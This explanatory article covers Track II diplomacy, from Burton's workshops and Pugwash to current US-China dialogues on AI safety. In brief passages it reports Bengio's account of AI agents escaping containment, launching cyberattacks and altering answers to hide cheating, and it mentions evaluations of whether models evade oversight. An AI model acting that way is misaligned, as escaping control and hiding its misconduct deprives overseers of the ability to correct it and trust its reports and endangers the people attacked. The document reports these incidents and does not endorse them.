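# Track II Diplomacy and Scientist-to-Scientist Dialogues on AI Safety

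## What unofficial diplomacy is and how it came to AI

Track II diplomacy, also written Track Two or Track 2, is unofficial dialogue between private individuals from states in conflict or rivalry. Most participants are scientists, scholars, retired officials or staff of non-governmental organisations, and they discuss problems that their governments cannot settle or do not yet want to address. None of them can commit a state. Only official diplomacy, known as Track I, can do that, because governments conduct it through ministers, diplomats and others with the authority to sign. In Track 1.5, serving officials meet private individuals, usually "in a personal capacity", which means that the officials' remarks do not bind their ministry. Fraser (2012), in *Track Two Diplomacy*, also uses "Track 1.5" for meetings where the private participants work under something close to instructions from their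 governments.

During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists and public figures used unofficial meetings to discuss nuclear weapons. Today, scientists and public figures, many of them American or Chinese, use similar meetings to discuss artificial intelligence (AI) and the harm it might do.

### The practice and its name

John Burton, a former senior Australian diplomat at University College London, began holding unofficial workshops in 1965. Emery (1966), a colleague from the Tavistock Institute who worked on the first workshop, recalled Burton's worry that political science could not advance without active involvement in international conflict. Burton saw little use in inviting officials, since they come to defend positions. *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty*, an essay from CIPS, a research centre in Ottawa, explains that he wanted what he called "influentials", people who were free to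 think of ideas and close enough to those in power to pass them on.

Burton's first case was the Konfrontasi, a low-level but bitter dispute in which Indonesia opposed Malaysia's independence and its possession of northern Borneo. According to Mitchell's history of the workshops, representatives from Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore met a panel of academics in London for a week in December 1965. The academics proposed no settlement, but tried to get the participants to stop repeating bargaining positions and analyse the dispute together as a shared problem. Burton called the method "controlled communication". *Controlled Communication in the Resolution of Conflict* (Burton, 1969) likens it to social casework, in which the caseworker helps clients find their own remedy rather than prescribing one.

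The week grew into a series that ran until May 1966, when leaders of the three countries were already negotiating officially to end the confrontation. Mitchell finds strong evidence that ideas and drafts from London contributed to the settlement they reached. Fraser notes that scholars still argue over how much the workshops mattered. Because the unofficial and official talks overlapped, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the settlement, and the same difficulty applies to most later claims about Track II's influence.

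A second workshop, on Cyprus in the autumn of 1966, brought no settlement, though tension on the island eased afterwards and official talks opened in early 1968. Burton's group then ran into trouble with other conflicts. After the Six Day War of 1967, the Palestinians were unwilling to meet Israelis. The British government regarded Rhodesia as its own business, and war between India and Pakistan in 1971 stopped a workshop on Kashmir at the last moment. Because the method relied on persuasion alone, it could do little when a party refused to come or a government left no room for outsiders.

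Unofficial diplomacy got its name later, from Joseph Montville, an officer in the US foreign service. If official diplomacy was Track One, everything else could be Track Two. *Foreign Policy According to Freud* (Davidson and Montville, 1981), an article in the magazine *Foreign Policy*, argued that Americans and Russians could talk constructively about many subjects, from strategic arms limits to the usefulness of covert action. It defined Track Two interaction as "unofficial, non-structured", open-minded, often altruistic, and "strategically optimistic, based on best case analysis", a definition Montville quotes in his 2006 essay *Track Two Diplomacy*. The definition rested on the assumption that appeals to good will and reasonableness can ease a conflict.

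Textbooks tend to quote a drier definition of Montville's, in which members of adversarial groups meet informally to develop strategies, influence public opinion and organise resources that might help to resolve the conflict. This version leaves out good will, so a reader can accept it without sharing the optimism of 1981. By 1987 Montville had also added that Track Two was "in no way a substitute" for relations between governments. It was meant to help leaders by exploring possible solutions out of public view, without the pressure to bargain for advantage.

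Many officials still disliked the idea. The US Congress had passed the Logan Act against freelance diplomacy in 1799, after a private citizen, Dr Logan, went to Paris to discuss relations between the two countries with the French government. George Shultz, a former US Secretary of State, recalled telling the State Department more than once to inform a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with some unofficial initiative. Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015), an essay by the Canadian scholar Peter Jones, quotes Shultz and partly sides with the critics. Jones argues that the word "diplomacy" was probably a mistake, because people in these talks represent no state and should not try to.

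### Different talks for different purposes

Some dialogues aim to produce policy ideas, and others aim to improve relations. Scholars whom Fraser cites call a process "hard" when it is meant to help governments negotiate an agreement, and "soft" when participants exchange views and information so that each side understands the other's policies. The number of treaties that result is the wrong measure of soft dialogue. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist who takes part in US–China talks on economics, told NPR that such meetings are useful because they offer "a sort of road map of the different points of view" (*When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, 2026).

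Dialogues also differ in how they relate to official negotiations. Many prepare for them. The Oslo Accords of 1993 between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) began with unofficial contacts that a Norwegian scholar set up and officials later took over. Other dialogues substitute for official negotiations that do not exist. Influential Israelis and Palestinians, for example, were already meeting privately when Israeli law forbade citizens to meet anyone affiliated with the PLO. Unofficial talks can also run alongside official ones. In May 2024, at about the time American and Chinese envoys held their governments' first dialogue on AI in Geneva, experts from the two countries were in Thailand for the latest round of an unofficial series, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024).

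Unofficial dialogues differ in who attends. The Pugwash conferences began in 1957 and grew out of a manifesto in which Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and others called on the world's scientists to discuss how to avoid nuclear war. The Dartmouth conferences, which began in 1960, brought together American and Soviet citizens whom the organisers chose partly for their political credibility with the administration of the day. Scientists can judge whether a technical proposal would work, while former officials can better guess whether a ministry would accept it and know whom to call. Jones describes the drawback of relying on former officials as the "autonomy dilemma". People close to government can get an idea heard, but they are few and tend to think alike, while a more independent group may think more freely, but officials may not know or trust its members.

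Jones (2015), in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, reviews attempts to define the field by its activities, its participants and its place in a negotiation, and concludes that "no typology can ever really capture the large multiplicity of cases". One well-known scheme has nine tracks, with separate numbers for business, religion and the media. But Jones also thinks vagueness is harmful, because without an agreed idea of sound practice the field is open to amateurs, and critics can condemn all of it based on one bad case. The sensible course is to ask what the organisers of each dialogue want from it and whether they have invited people who could bring that about.

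### How talk could matter

Scholars use "transfer" to mean the movement of ideas, information or people from an unofficial dialogue into official policy. In the simplest case, a participant takes an idea to officials when they need one. Scientists can go further and test a technical solution themselves, as American and Soviet seismologists did in the 1980s with instruments for detecting nuclear tests. Repeated meetings can also build working relationships, so that some people in later official talks already know one another, as happened in the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. Participants can also sign a joint public statement as individuals, hoping that governments will find a shared expert view harder to ignore.

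### The AI terms

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their generality is important because a model that helps a company repair its software can also help a criminal break into it. Singer (May 2026) observed in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that two of the leading American models had already found security flaws that experts had missed for decades.

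An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, especially anything dangerous. Singer compares it to a car's crash test before sale, but notes that a car does not change much after it leaves the factory, while developers update a model after release and users discover abilities in it that nobody had tested. Evaluations also have few common standards. One widely used method is the "red team", a group of people who try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix the fault.

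Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, used to be a largely theoretical worry. In September 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped their containment at leading companies, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide that they had cheated. According to *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, the companies admit that their products pose catastrophic risks but describe themselves as locked in a race.

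An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model or alter it, including by training away its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. This complicates diplomacy because a company's promise to watch for misuse covers only the copies on its own machines.

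### Why AI suits unofficial talks

The United States and China, the two leading states in AI, distrust each other. In the weeks before President Trump and President Xi met in September 2026, NPR reported, Washington accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property by "distilling" American models, or training their own systems on the models' outputs. Beijing attacked American export controls on advanced chips and spoke of a Cold War playbook. Official talks have been limited. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), although US officials had announced plans for an incident line. Private conversation is still possible despite this distrust. R. David Edelman, an American participant in a long-running dialogue with Chinese experts, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue has always depended on mutual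 interest rather than mutual trust.

That interest comes from risks that cross borders. Singer argues that a model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen can do harm anywhere, and both governments fear that non-state actors, such as terrorists or criminal gangs, will use AI for hacking or to make biological weapons. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, also describes shared risks that neither country can manage alone. But NPR found the Americans more concerned with cyber weaknesses and loss of control, and the Chinese more concerned with the stability of their political system and self-reliance in hardware.

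Another reason for unofficial dialogue is that companies build frontier AI, with much help from universities, whereas in nuclear arms control governments owned the weapons. Edelman notes that no state has a monopoly on frontier AI. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* similarly says that in both countries key expertise sits in company laboratories, academia, safety organisations and think tanks, outside the circles that make policy. Few officials have time to spend a hundred hours in a dialogue or write a fifty-page study of one element of the problem, Edelman adds, while the technology moves faster than either government can follow.

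The same facts create hazards, because company experts bring commercial interests and discussing dangers can reveal dangerous information. *Topics for Track IIs*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS, distinguishes two such risks: spreading knowledge of how to build systems with offensive uses, and revealing how capable a country's or a company's systems already are. The brief still finds many topics that participants can safely discuss, including lessons from regulation, the governance of evaluations, red lines (behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should have) and safety methods that do little to make a model more powerful.

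### The main dialogues on AI

Organisers hold many of these meetings in private, so any list is partial. The researcher Samm Sacks told NPR of several in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026 alone. The best-known series are these:

- **International Dialogues on AI Safety:** senior Chinese and Western scientists, who have issued statements from IDAIS meetings since 2023; Siddiqui et al. (2025) class the series as Track II.
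- **Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University:** a US–China dialogue on AI and national security, in its seventh year in 2026.
- **Carnegie Endowment for International Peace:** talks between American and Chinese AI experts, which Scott Singer convenes.
- **National Committee on US–China Relations:** several Track II dialogues under a non-profit whose incoming president, Sarah Beran, considers no topic more important for the two countries than AI.
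- **Center for Strategic and International Studies:** a broad US–China dialogue on economics that includes AI.
- **International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety:** a multinational meeting that Singapore organises, closer to Track 1.5; the second took place in May 2026, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) came out of it.

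## How an unofficial dialogue is organised and run

### Conveners and money

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security began at a peace forum in Beijing in July 2019, where Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held a session on AI governance. Afterwards, people from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, asked a former Chinese vice foreign minister whether the two sides could start a dialogue on the subject. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, described this exchange in the Brookings Institution's *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a webinar with members of both teams. The first round took place in October 2019. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count 14 rounds by June 2026, about two a year, in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*.

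Chris Meserole, who helped start the series at Brookings, said the founders feared an arms race between governments that barely spoke to each other about AI. They kept the dialogue to two countries because they believed the rules limiting nuclear weapons had begun between the superpowers and then spread to other countries.

The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the dialogue, according to the Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, a public statement of April 2024. Donors can bring their own causes to a dialogue. Minderoo's founder, Andrew Forrest, opened the 2025 webinar with the slogan "no harm to citizens", and Colin Kahl, the head of the American team, introduced him with a reminder that Brookings is independent. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson's essay from the dialogue, also starts from the harm that military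 AI might do to civilians. The donor may not have influenced this, since protecting civilians is a basic rule of the law of war, but outsiders cannot tell.

INHR, whose president is Eric Richardson, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, very probably convened the dialogue series that met in Thailand in May 2024, though DefenseScoop did not name the convener. INHR and CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* reports that their US–China–international dialogue convened a working group in Thailand that month. The group's subject was AI and biotechnology, the new theme that an American participant had described to DefenseScoop. In December 2024, CNAS also published testing guidelines that match the draft the Americans took to Thailand.

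The series may have had an earlier host, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. The Centre's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* came from two years of consultation among Chinese, American and other experts. When Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, joined the series around 2020, the participants were working on a code of this kind.

### Participants

Organisers want people whom officials will listen to. Kahl had been under secretary of defense for policy, and Shanahan had been the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. On the Chinese side, Tsinghua's CISS accepts research commissions from the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance, according to its interim report on a similar dialogue with Europeans, *中欧人工智能与国际安全二轨对话阶段性报告*. The INHR/CNAS dialogue brings together a broader mix of retired generals, diplomats, technical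 specialists and business people from 13 countries, including Russia and India.

Choosing people for their access can narrow the discussion to geopolitics. According to a critical commentary in China-US Focus, most participants in recent dialogues on AI come from foreign policy or the military, and few are technical experts or people from industry.

Even well-connected participants cannot speak for their governments. When a journalist asked the webinar panel how the two armed forces differed in their use of AI, Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games for the dialogue, replied that nobody present could speak for either military. Listeners can also mistake one person's opinion for a national position. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, had the impression that his Chinese colleagues doubted that artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or exceeds human abilities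 in all areas) would arrive soon. Lu Chuanying of the Chinese team did doubt it but stressed that this was a personal view, and Xiao added that Chinese scientists were fiercely debating the question.

Keeping the same participants helps with both problems because they learn how much weight to give one another's remarks. Xiao described a pool of nearly 30 Chinese experts who meet on their own between rounds and contribute even when they cannot attend.

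### Venue, travel and privacy

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams meet in neutral countries, and met online during the pandemic. Their ninth round took place in Munich in February 2024. When they meet in a third country, neither delegation has to ask the rival government for visas, although the host may still require them. Staff of Chinese state universities and institutes also generally need their employer's permission to travel abroad for work. Organisers may therefore not know until late who will come, and a large pool of experts makes it easier to find a substitute. Some dialogues meet in one of the participants' own countries. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of four days of meetings in Beijing.

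The Brookings and Tsinghua teams agreed at the start to keep their talks private, and published nothing for the first few years. Meserole thought this reduced the pressure on them. He also gave much credit to dinners and side conversations, and thought the teams were lucky that they got to know each other in person before the pandemic forced them online.

Privacy makes the talks hard for outsiders to assess. To "protect the process", Shanahan and another American participant asked DefenseScoop to hold its article until the Thailand meeting had ended. Most of what outsiders know about either series comes from participants who believe in it.

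### The agenda and the exercises

Official talks have gone badly without preparation. In a July 2026 Brookings podcast, Hass called the Biden administration's one AI dialogue with China "shambolic", because the two governments arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what they would achieve. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find that official US–China channels last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them.

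Before their early rounds, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams exchanged written memos. Meserole thought the most useful ones were each side's descriptions of how AI systems fail. If one country believes that its rival does not understand these failures and will deploy unsafe weapons anyway, it has a reason to hurry and cut corners itself. The memos gave each team evidence that the other understood the failures, and its members could use that evidence at home against people who wanted to rush.

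The teams then moved on to hypothetical crises. Schneider wrote scenarios in which an accident could have happened to either country, so that nobody had to defend their own side. When the teams met in person, she mixed the Americans and Chinese and had them work out how to stop an AI error from escalating a conventional war. Sometimes the Chinese team proposed the scenarios, and Schneider found that the difference between the two sides' choices showed what each feared most.

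The Thailand series used a similar exercise to settle a disagreement about method. According to a former senior US official who spoke to DefenseScoop anonymously, the Chinese participants preferred to begin with broad principles, while the Americans wanted to go "from principles to practice". In the exercise, a faulty algorithm causes a weapon belonging to one of two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, to hit the other's aircraft and kill the pilot. The country that owns the weapon has to persuade the other that it meant no harm.

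The players quickly saw that nobody would believe such a claim in a tense relationship. A government could support it only if it had already done extensive work on safety standards and been open about how it prepared the weapon. The official called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who now saw that principles alone would not be enough. The article includes no Chinese participant's account of the exercise, so the claim about what they learned comes from the American side.

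Discussing details also led to arguments. In a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official said something like "we need a 75% safety level". The Americans asked whether he would accept a 25 per cent risk of an accident, and he replied, "Yeah, what's the cost of that? One dead American?" The former US official said the Chinese official may have been joking, but remembered the exchange as contentious. The series continued, which suggests that the working relationships could withstand such an argument.

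### Choosing topics

Organisers can look for topics that governments avoid. Before the official talks of 2024, Xiao and Zhu predicted in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that governments would find general AI governance easier to discuss than military AI, so they wanted unofficial groups to keep working on military AI.

Another approach is to start where the two countries already agree. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, searched for such agreement in 44 documents, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. These included regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that accompany new models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each country tells its own people.

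They read the documents line by line in the original languages, extracted 430 passages and labelled each with the risks or governance methods it discussed. Two authors then separately rated the overlap between the countries on each subject and settled their differences by discussion. A "strong" rating meant most or all of the material agreed. "Moderate" meant partial agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant the two countries mostly understood or emphasised the subject differently.

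| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested groups together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; unexplainable decisions; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking |
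| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The "moderate" ratings can hide a good deal of disagreement. Both countries worry about AI and dangerous chemicals, for example, but a Chinese state-linked test placed hazardous chemicals under illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. In American documents, the concern is whether a model makes it easier to build a weapon than the internet alone does. Two experts could agree that models need testing for chemical risks but have quite different tests in mind.

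Siddiqui and colleagues would leave national-security evaluations mainly to governments. They suggest that unofficial dialogues take up newer ideas, such as registering powerful models or setting computing-power thresholds above which extra rules apply. Scientists could discuss how to use AI to make AI safer. This division is hard to reconcile with the advice of Xiao and Zhu. Officials can share secret test results that private experts lack, but this helps little when officials are unwilling to discuss the subject at all.

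The study is also dated, since 161 of its 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. The study acknowledges this, and also that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams might never have discussed AI and nuclear weapons if they had first looked for overlap between documents. Schneider recalled that their first set of scenarios included nuclear use, and that the participants were ready to discuss it.

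### What participants can safely say

IAPS sorts topics by whether a useful discussion would need non-public information. Its 2024 brief gives a lower-risk and a riskier version of most themes:

| Theme | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Company practices | Lessons from audits, red teams and safety policies | Details of how a company audits a particular model |
| National rules | Whether to have one regulator or several | Government plans; dangers seen in unreleased models |
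| International rules | New institutions; red lines | Evidence from experiments on unreleased models |
| Stopping the spread of dangerous AI | When researchers should withhold results | How developers protect a model's parameters |
| Safety techniques | Keeping interacting systems safe; spotting abnormal behaviour; discouraging systems from seeking power | Better ways to use human feedback in training |
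| Evaluations | Whether a model can evade human oversight | Whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks |

Human feedback is among the riskier topics to share because a model that follows instructions better is safer but also more useful, including to an army. Explaining a test for dangerous abilities may teach a rival how to bring them out, because testers often prompt or retrain a model until it performs as well as it can. IAPS considers tests of whether a model evades oversight safer to share, since it is hard to see how a rival could use a disobedient system as a weapon. That distinction looks less secure after the incidents that Bengio described to the Security Council, because the agents that escaped also launched cyberattacks.

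Participants can give away information without stating it. If one mentions that a company has begun testing for a dangerous capability, others may infer that its models are close to having it. IAPS admits that discussions of the topics it considers safer would often be more productive if participants could draw on secret evidence, and it does not try to settle how to weigh safety against secrecy.

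Export controls place a similar limit on what participants can discuss. American controls cover technical knowledge as well as goods, so telling a foreign national about a controlled technology can count as an export. The rules generally do not cover information that is already public. China also restricts exports of certain technologies, including some used in AI. Meeting online removes the need for visas, but the same limits apply to video calls.

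New controls can harm a dialogue even when they do not restrict what its members may say. The US Commerce Department issued one such control in November 2026, a rule on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced computing. Xiao has said that each round of sanctions makes the talks more difficult.

### Briefing officials and deciding what to publish

Before the Thailand meeting, the American team discussed its plans with Pentagon officials responsible for policy and emerging technology, and arranged to see them again afterwards. One participant told DefenseScoop that former officials can "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues, and hoped that the Chinese did the same. The Americans cannot be sure what reaches Beijing, though the former senior official assumed that Chinese intelligence would file its own report.

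Edelman, a former US official, said in the July 2026 podcast that the talks let governments explore ideas with "total deniability". Governments can adopt a proposal or walk away from it, which also makes it easy for officials to ignore a briefing. Some meetings give them little to use. Hass said progress had been "very jagged", with rounds that seemed to achieve nothing and then sudden advances. An official or donor could easily misjudge the series from a single meeting.

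By April 2024 the Brookings and Tsinghua teams were ready to announce some points of agreement. Both held that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, especially the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and keep force proportionate. They also agreed that these weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control, that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the two sides needed a shared glossary. Their statement included no way to check whether either military followed these principles.

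Members of the two teams also publish under their own names. Sisson's essay appeared with replies from Kahl and from Sun Chenghao of CISS. Kahl proposed that the two militaries exchange their principles for testing AI and the way they document it, but "not code", which is similar to the compromise between openness and secrecy that IAPS recommends. With signed essays, the group doesn't have to negotiate every sentence, but readers can't be sure what the other members accept. In the National Committee's digital economy dialogue, by contrast, the discussions are off the record but the delegations release an agreed text with a list of their members.

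Agreed texts take time, and negotiation can soften them. In Thailand, the Americans hoped to finalise standards for investigating accidents with military AI. Neither country would let the other's government lead an inquiry, so each needed standards that would let it trust the other to find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until the fault was fixed. The text appeared that December, after nearly two years of work, as CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). Some of its 22 practices are specific, such as testing systems in conditions as close as possible to those of real use. On accidents, though, CNAS's summary says only that governments and international agencies "should consider establishing standards" for investigating "high consequence incidents".

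## How Pugwash and Soviet–American study groups influenced arms control

Many participants in the Cold War's nuclear talks have written about them, and parts of the Soviet archives have opened, so historians can study those talks more closely than today's talks on AI. Scientists from the rival blocs began meeting regularly in 1957. Admirers credit them with contributing to the 1963 test ban treaty, the 1972 missile defence treaty and a 1987 change in Soviet negotiating policy. In each case, it is much easier to show that scientists discussed an idea than that governments acted because of those discussions.

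### The manifesto and the first conference

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that was far more powerful than its designers had expected. Fallout from the test, Castle Bravo, gave the crew of a Japanese fishing boat radiation sickness, and one man died. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) treat this accident as crucial to the origins of Pugwash. The accident made fallout a worldwide worry, and scientists began to challenge official assurances that bomb tests did little harm.

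The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote a statement about nuclear weapons in close cooperation with Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and communist. Albert Einstein signed it in April 1955, days before he died. In Pugwash's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who also signed it, calls it Einstein's "last message". Russell presented the manifesto to the press at Caxton Hall in London on 9 July 1955. Nine of the eleven signatories had won Nobel Prizes, and only one, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, came from the Soviet bloc. The signatories warned that the future of the human race was in doubt, asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully and called on scientists to "assemble in conference".

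Russell had sent a draft to the Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn. The party leadership approved a cautiously positive reply that asked for a meeting to edit the text, but no meeting took place and no Soviet scientist signed. The historian Fabian Lüscher uses Soviet archives to describe this exchange in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, edited by Kraft and Sachse (2020). Russell and his colleagues then planned a conference in India for January 1957, but abandoned it because of the Suez crisis. Finally, Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel magnate, offered to pay for a meeting at his estate in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia.

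Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including China, met at Pugwash in July 1957. They agreed to try to influence governments, keep a channel open between scientists and educate the public. They also set up a Continuing Committee, which chose the guests and the programme for later meetings. Scientists could attend only by invitation and came as individuals, "representing nobody but ourselves", as Rotblat put it. According to *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), the committee imposed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The organisers circulated papers in advance, kept small rooms free for private conversations, and arranged picnics and concerts.

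The founders also claimed that scientists shared a common language and could set aside national loyalties during a discussion. Kraft and Sachse call these claims "myths" because delegates argued along national lines at every meeting, especially during crises. But the myths were useful because they gave scientists a reason to come and to return after a bad year. By 1967, about 430 people had attended at least one conference.

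### Soviet control and American suspicion

The Communist Party's Central Committee approved the Soviet delegates. Three of the four who went to Nova Scotia were scientists. The fourth, Vladimir Pavlichenko, came as a translator and monitored the meeting for the KGB. The delegation's leader, Aleksandr Topchiev, was a chemist, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and a party member since 1932. When Russell asked him in October 1956 about the uprising that had just begun in Hungary, Topchiev avoided trouble by answering that he could not give an accurate account because no Soviet newspapers were available in Wales.

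The Soviet Communist Party saw at once how it could use the conferences. In August 1957 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, pointed out that a growing movement of scientists against nuclear tests would strengthen Soviet demands for disarmament. Within about a month the authorities had collected 198 scientists' signatures for a Soviet test ban proposal, placed articles about Pugwash in the main newspapers and gathered more than 2,000 scientists and scholars in Moscow. For the second conference, in 1958, the delegates received twelve pages of directives, including instructions to use the launch of Sputnik to argue for a test ban and to insist that civilian nuclear plants posed no danger.

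Yet the officials who supervised Topchiev also read what he wrote. At the 1958 conference, the Hungarian-born American physicist Leo Szilard suggested private talks between ten or fifteen American and Soviet scientists. Topchiev took the idea to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, with the support of the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme. The party leadership approved it that June, although the talks did not happen until December 1960. Soviet participants had less freedom to speak, but few Western participants could have got a proposal to the top of their own government so quickly. Kraft and Sachse describe Rotblat and his American colleague Eugene Rabinowitch as political outsiders at home.

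Supervision also makes the Soviet records hard to interpret. The public statement after the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow described the discussions as "cordial and constructive", but the Soviet delegates told their superiors that they had argued with the Americans from the start. As Lüscher points out in the volume by Kraft and Sachse, the delegates had to show that they had defended the party line, so their account may exaggerate the conflict that the public statement hides.

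Many Americans thought Pugwash served Moscow. In 1961 the US Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee published a staff analysis of the conferences, which Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, cite among the attacks on Pugwash as a communist front. Eaton added to this suspicion by praising Khrushchev, accepting the Lenin Peace Prize and, in September 1960, telling a news agency that "his" conference would meet in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Sachse found that the strongest reaction came from the three American members of the Continuing Committee rather than from the government. The committee broke with Eaton to protect its reputation for neutrality.

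The directives and the KGB translator gave some grounds for the suspicion. The senators worried about Soviet influence on Americans, but American influence on Soviet policy is better documented. Washington's attitude began to change after the Moscow conference. Two American participants, Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow, joined President Kennedy's White House staff a few weeks later, Wiesner as science adviser. The American and British governments sent advisers to later meetings, though the State Department still forbade some of its arms control advisers to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

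### The black box and the test ban

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban on nuclear tests since 1958. The hardest part was telling a small underground explosion from an earthquake. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, experts agreed that a good network of stations could identify at least 90 per cent of seismic events equivalent to five kilotons, but smaller explosions were harder to identify. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet leaders saw these visits as a cover for spying.

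In 1959 the American and Soviet governments sent experts to official talks on the seismic evidence, but the talks did not settle the matter. According to Physics Today, the experts interpreted the data along national lines. The Americans stressed the limits of any monitoring system, and the Soviets disagreed. The experts had the same training as the scientists at Pugwash, but they were there to defend a negotiating position.

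In September 1962, at the Pugwash conference in London, a group of American and Soviet scientists proposed a compromise. Each country would accept automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", in its earthquake zones. Each station would record tremors inside a sealed case, with no foreign staff living on site. An international body would collect the recordings and could check the seals for signs of tampering. A station close to an earthquake gets a clearer signal than one thousands of kilometres away, so the boxes would leave fewer suspicious events for inspectors to visit.

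The Soviet government adopted the idea within three months. On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering three black boxes on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year. On the same day, a British minister told Parliament that unmanned stations could help with detection but "could not identify all seismic events", so some inspection would still be necessary (Hansard, 1962). According to a March 1963 newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, Washington also saw the boxes as a supplement to inspections, while Moscow hoped they would break the deadlock over control.

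Kennedy and Khrushchev then disagreed over the number of inspections. Khrushchev believed the United States would accept two to four, based on a conversation between an American ambassador and a Soviet diplomat. Kennedy replied that the ambassador had mentioned eight to ten. By March, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, the Americans had come down to seven and the Soviets would not accept more than three. Khrushchev complained to Norman Cousins, the American editor who had started the Dartmouth conferences, that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections and then looked foolish.

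Better instruments could not close this gap, because the number of inspections had become a political issue. Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and many senators distrusted any ban they thought the Soviets could evade. Khrushchev had already lost some authority by offering three inspections. In August 1963 the three governments signed a limited treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. Each country could check compliance with its own equipment, so the treaty needed neither inspectors nor black boxes.

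The Pugwash proposal thus reached the top of the Soviet government quickly but had little visible effect on the treaty. Other causes explain the agreement better. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, and public alarm about fallout favoured a ban on atmospheric tests. Scientists had helped create that alarm, which may have been their larger contribution. Detection was also improving independently of the dialogue. In 1962 Time reported that American instruments had picked up a French underground test more than 5,000 miles away, which supported Wiesner's preference for giving up listening posts on Soviet soil.

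Still, negotiators returned to the idea of sealed stations in the test ban talks of the late 1970s, and in 1986 American scientists put their own seismometers near the main Soviet test site. Seismology suited this kind of cooperation because experts from both countries could examine the same physical signal. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that nothing comparable exists yet for AI, because no measurement can reliably reveal a harmful outcome before it happens.

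### The case against missile defence

The scientists' best claim to influence concerns anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Both superpowers were developing them in the early 1960s. Most people assumed that defending cities was good, but a group of American scientists and strategists had come to think it was bad.

Suppose a country wants to be able to hit its rival with 100 warheads, because it believes this threat deters an attack. If the rival builds defences that can stop 200 warheads, the country will want 300, which speeds up the arms race. If the rival then strikes first and destroys 200 of the 300, its defences can stop the remaining 100, removing the threat of retaliation. The defences would therefore also give each government a reason to fire first in a crisis.

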